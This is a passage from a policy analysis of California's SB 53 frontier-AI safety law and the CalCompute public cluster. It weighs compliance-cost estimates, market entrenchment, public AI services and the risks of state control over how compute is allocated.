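Trade groups still asked Wiener to specify who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. New York's similar law excludes companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If a court treated the Californian startup as a frontier developer, the startup would have only the basic duties, and the Attorney General could not fine it under the transparency and reporting rules.

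The same startup might benefit from CalCompute if the cluster admitted it. Sixteen H100s for a month would be worth about $32,000 and would help the startup build a product. But this would be an ordinary subsidy, because the startup would have no compliance costs to offset.

Only the company with $300 million in revenue might both pay F and receive S. SB 1047 had no revenue test, so a company that spent $190 million on a run of more than 10^26 FLOP would have had the same duties as Google. Under SB 53, the company with $300 million in revenue would have to publish a basic report on each new model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. A tenth of a 1,000-GPU cluster for a year would give it 876,000 GPU-hours, worth about $2.4 million, which is more than most estimates of F.

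But this company has the weakest claim to public compute, which is meant for users who could not otherwise afford it. The cluster's operator would have to explain why a company that can raise $190 million for one training run should get access before researchers with four GPUs each. The free compute would also cover only 1.3 percent of the run, so it would hardly affect whether the company could compete.

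### What compliance costs

The best available estimates of F come from rules that resemble the Californian ones. The most detailed is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules. It costed Article 28b, a demanding draft of the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, which required outside evaluation, technical documentation and a system for managing quality. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, The Future Society estimated:

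- €644,000 for internal evaluations, by a team of five working for a little over five months at San Francisco salaries
- €410,000 for external evaluations
- €360,000 for documentation and quality management

The total compliance cost is about €1.4 million (roughly $1.5 million). The Future Society put this at 0.07 percent of the investment needed to build the model. That percentage understates the burden because the investment of almost €2 billion includes buying all the chips, which the developer could reuse for later models. The compliance cost is about 0.8 percent of the run's $190 million rental price.

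These figures also show how fixed costs affect smaller projects. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the computing, compliance still cost about €824,000, or 1.34 percent of the investment. California's bills exclude these models, but a rule that covered them would burden their developers much more, relative to their budgets, than it would burden the leading companies.

Rinehart (2025), a critic of AI regulation, reached figures of a similar size in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. Rinehart asked several language models to read an early version of New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The version they read required outside audits and banned the release of unreasonably risky models, so it was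 closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53.

The Commerce Department gave a lower estimate for the federal reporting rule it proposed under President Biden. It expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or 333 hours per company, as Rinehart (2025) calculates in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* Three trade groups told the department that its 5,000-hour total was much too low, and the chief executive of a payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

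Rinehart also quotes market rates of $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants and $395 for software engineers. The table converts hours into dollars at those rates.

| Estimate | Cost to one developer | Share of a $190 million run |
|---|---|---|
| Draft EU rules, per model (The Future Society) | $1.5 million | 0.8% |
| Early RAISE Act, first year (Rinehart) | $160,000 to $1.1 million | 0.1% to 0.6% |
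| Early RAISE Act, later years (Rinehart) | $40,000 to $630,000 | 0.02% to 0.3% |
| Federal reporting rule, official hours | $50,000 to $130,000 | 0.03% to 0.07% |
| Federal reporting rule, payments executive | $570,000 to $815,500 | 0.3% to 0.4% |

None of these figures is reliable by itself. The Future Society made a rough calculation to support its own position, and the language models' estimates of paperwork are guesses. Rinehart concludes that officials tend to underestimate compliance costs, but the evidence on the federal rule is mixed. ChatGPT's estimate of 280 hours and Grok's of 380 were close to the official 333, and only Claude's, at 1,140, was far higher. Official figures can also err in either direction. Rinehart cites a federal review that found one agency had underestimated a paperwork burden by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million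 hours.

Still, the estimates come from people who disagree about regulation, and none exceeds 1 percent of the run's cost. Even if the highest estimate were ten times too low, F would be about $15 million, or 8 percent of that cost.

Some estimates in the debate over European law put the percentage much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of the total cost of an AI system. That might be right for a small system with a small budget. For a $190 million training run, 17 percent would be $32 million, enough to employ about 160 people at $200,000 each, which is far more than any of these rules would need.

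The estimates also leave out the cost of delay. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues against cutting safety rules to win a race, lists delay among its opponents' main complaints, along with the claim that compliance costs are fatal to startups. Delay could be expensive because a company that rents 10,000 H100s pays about $20 million a month for them, although it could use them for other work while it waited to release a model. SB 1047 might have caused delays because it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and their lawyers would have had to decide what that meant. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report by the time they release a model, but they don't need anyone's permission to release it.

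### How much SB 53 entrenches large firms

SB 53 imposes its full duties on about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*. Suppose the full duties cost each company $1.5 million a year, as much as the draft European rules, and the basic duties take 333 hours.

| Developer's annual revenue | Duties under SB 53 | Cost as a share of revenue |
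|---|---|---|
| $300 million | Basic | 0.02% to 0.04% |
| $501 million | Full | 0.3% |
| $50 billion | Full | 0.003% |

The burden is heaviest, relative to revenue, for a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue, which pays 100 times as large a share as a company with $50 billion. The resulting entrenchment effect is real but very small. Few companies would turn down new customers to avoid spending $1.5 million, and an investor willing to fund a $190 million training run is unlikely to withdraw over it.

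Other barriers to competition matter much more. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, attributes the concentration of the AI market to large upfront investments and economies of scale. A big company can spread the cost of a model over more customers, which lets it charge less than a smaller rival. The investment required is also growing quickly. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites projections that leading models in late 2027 will cost $1 billion to $3 billion each. $1.5 million would be 0.05 to 0.15 percent of that cost.

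F could rise if lawmakers add duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that Illinois already requires outside evaluation of frontier models. GovOps wants California to require independent testing. Companies can reuse some of their work across states, because all nine of the laws, bills and voluntary frameworks that CSIS compared require a published safety framework, risk assessments and measures to reduce risk. But outside testing would cost more than paperwork. If testing cost $5 million a year and the legislature extended the requirement to the company with $300 million in revenue, F would be 1.7 percent of that company's revenue.

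Public compute would be a clumsy way to offset the effect of safety rules on competition. To give one company $5 million worth of computing at October's price, a public cluster would have to set aside about 208 H100s for a full year. Five such companies would use up a 1,000-GPU cluster, leaving nothing for universities. The legislature could help these companies more cheaply by exempting them, basing fees on revenue, or paying part of their testing costs.

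### Slower ways that public compute could help competition

The argument that public compute helps competition therefore depends on what its users do later. A researcher might develop a new method on a public cluster and then start a company. She would probably lose her academic access, but she would already have the method.

Studies of older supercomputers offer some support for the first half of this argument. *Assessing the effect of high performance computing capabilities on academic research output* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2015) examined how efficiently American university departments turned their resources into research. It found that having a supercomputer on campus made chemistry, physics, civil engineering and history departments more efficient. HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) reports that chemistry departments with access were twice as efficient as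 those without, and civil engineering departments were 35 percent more efficient.

The study found no benefit in computer science, the field closest to AI. That result is probably out of date, because most computer scientists at the time did not need a supercomputer, whereas many AI researchers now need GPUs. But it suggests that a cluster may not help every department equally.

The evidence on industry is weaker. Le and Tang, in *Impacts of academic R&D on high-tech manufacturing products*, studied 28 countries from 1991 to 2005 and used supercomputer capacity as a measure of investment in high-tech research. They found that academic research had a larger effect on the growth of high-tech manufacturing than industry or government research. They call this evidence tentative. Countries with many supercomputers also tend to have good universities and rich companies, so the effect of the machines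 is hard to isolate. Manufacturing is also very different from AI startups. Neither study tracked which researchers founded companies.

Economists have estimated that XSEDE, a National Science Foundation programme that shared supercomputers across the country, was worth more to the United States than it cost the federal government. That is a good argument for funding research computing, but it does not show that any market became more competitive.

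Trained people are a more certain product of a public cluster. Research staff are among a frontier developer's largest expenses, and a larger supply of people who can train models would make hiring cheaper for newcomers, but also for Google, which can pay higher salaries. People can leave a large company for a small one more easily in California than in most states, because its courts refuse to enforce most non-compete agreements. Even so, nobody can predict whether graduates trained on CalCompute would mostly strengthen startups or their larger competitors.

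Open research is also available to everyone. Garrido-Merchán cites the BigScience workshop, an international group of researchers who trained openly licensed language models on a publicly funded supercomputer. Training the largest, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, took less than 1 percent of the compute at which SB 53's duties begin. Small companies could use BLOOM without paying a developer for access. They may gain more from open research than large companies, which can afford to do the research themselves. But a company with a million GPUs can apply a published method on a scale that a startup cannot match.

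**Independent scrutiny** could help newcomers by making it easier to compare models. A hospital that cannot tell whether an unfamiliar company's model is safe will probably buy from a company it knows, but published test results from a university might change its mind. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that universities need the capacity to run such tests independently. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a rigorous audit as one based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", which a public cluster cannot supply. Scrutiny might also favour large companies if their models turned out to be the safest.

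### A public alternative to commercial AI

Public compute could affect competition most directly if a public body used it to offer AI services to the public. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) calls this "public AI": models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. It could be a chatbot that anyone may use, a national agency similar to a health service, or something like a library that helps people use many models.

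A public service would set a minimum standard that companies had to beat. If California's colleges could run an adequate chatbot for less than $10 per student per month, for example, OpenAI would have trouble charging them more than that. The service could have this effect even if most people kept using ChatGPT, as long as they could credibly threaten to switch.

Vincent and colleagues give another reason to combine public compute with regulation, unrelated to compensating companies. Officials who build and run AI systems learn how the technology works, which can help them write and enforce better rules. People outside government can also see and influence a public system more easily than they can a technical regulation.

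The main danger, as Vincent and colleagues acknowledge, is that public AI won't be good enough to matter. *Sovereign by necessity* is optimistic about part of this problem, since "a determined state can always build last year's model". The state could also avoid most of the training cost by starting with an open-weight model. Last year's model may be enough to help a student with an essay, but a software company that wants the best coding agent will not accept it. Such customers bring in much of the revenue that pays for the next model.

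Vincent and colleagues' argument includes no measurements of how public services have affected prices or quality. For it to apply to CalCompute, someone would also have to offer a public model, which SB 53 does not require.

### Objections from antimonopoly critics, industry and safety advocates

Critics of monopoly object that subsidies do not change the structure of the market. A startup with free GPU time still has to win customers who have built their work around a larger company's products, and the subsidy does not make it easier for those customers to leave. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws on economic research into switching costs, or what a customer loses by changing suppliers. When these costs are high, a company can attract customers with low prices and raise them once it is hard to leave.

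Marciniak adds that a market can appear more varied than it is. Competing models from several companies may all run on the same cloud or brand of chip. A public cluster might add to the dominant supplier's sales. According to The Future Society, GPUs account for 70 percent of hardware spending, so a $40 million cluster of Nvidia chips would send about $28 million to Nvidia.

The sum is trivial for Nvidia, and renting from a private cloud would also pay for Nvidia's chips indirectly. The state could buy from a competitor if one made suitable chips at a good price. The critics' argument about market structure is stronger. A cluster of 1,000 H100s has less than 0.1% of the computing power of Colossus 2, so it could not "dilute" the market as Economic Security Project predicted. The pricing rules that the legislature removed from SB 1047 would have done more to constrain the companies that control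 computing. Marciniak still recommends public research capacity, alongside competition policy and rules that make it easier to switch suppliers.

Industry critics object instead that a subsidy cannot justify a bad rule. If a report costs a company $100,000 and makes nobody safer, giving the company $100,000 worth of computing only moves the waste to the taxpayer. They are right, so each safety duty has to be worth its cost even without CalCompute.

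Many of the burdens that companies complain about have nothing to do with computing. In their letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups objected to fines of up to $1 million for what might be a paperwork error. They also said that a company might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days, a problem that free GPU time would not solve.

Legislators answered these complaints by reducing F. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists amendments that removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Those changes helped the companies covered by the law more than a public cluster that most of them would never use. Removing the audits also left the public with a weaker check on whether developers were following their own safety frameworks.

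Some safety advocates think narrow rules need no offset. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which considers requiring developers to argue in detail that their systems are safe, notes that a rule covering only a few frontier developers falls on companies that can absorb the cost. The sponsors of SB 53 similarly said it would not burden smaller companies. The cost estimates mostly support these claims. The argument will be weaker if capable models become cheap enough for small companies to train and the legislature extends the duties to those companies.

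If the safety advocates are right, CalCompute loses one of its justifications. Its supporters would have to defend it as a research programme, which a state could reasonably fund even without a safety law.

### Control over who gets the computing

A government that allocates computing power also gains power over the people who need it. Officials could reject projects that might embarrass them, or favour universities in politically important districts. They could do this quietly, because a cluster always has more applicants than it can serve and officials can usually find a plausible reason to reject one.

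Marciniak's account of when a private company's power becomes dangerous applies equally to a state. The danger is greatest when people need the service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to challenge them. A startup that failed to get time on CalCompute could rent GPUs elsewhere, but a professor with no cloud computing budget could not. The state would therefore have the most power over academics, including those who might criticise it in their work.

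At the size California can probably afford, CalCompute would not give the state much power over the AI industry. That power would be a more serious concern if a government ran a national AI agency that most researchers and public services depended on.

The Trump administration has already used AI funding as leverage, though over states rather than individual researchers. CSIS reports that the administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended limiting federal AI funding to states whose regulations might make the funding less effective. An executive order in December 2025 outlined possible restrictions on funding for states with "onerous AI laws". If officials applied that label to SB 53, California could lose federal money for computing for having passed a safety law. The safety rule would then reduce S, the opposite of what supporters of the pairing hope for.

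Garrido-Merchán draws several principles from Elinor Ostrom's research on shared resources, including clear rules about who may use a resource, monitors who answer to the users, and a quick and cheap way to settle disputes. CalCompute could adopt these protections by publishing every allocation, having researchers from outside the host university review applications, and letting rejected applicants appeal. SB 53 does not require any of these measures.

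Ostrom found that large shared systems tend to last when several overlapping bodies run them. A researcher in California might one day apply to CalCompute, NAIRR or a cluster on her own campus. An official at any one of them would then have less power to stop her work, if the others were funded separately.
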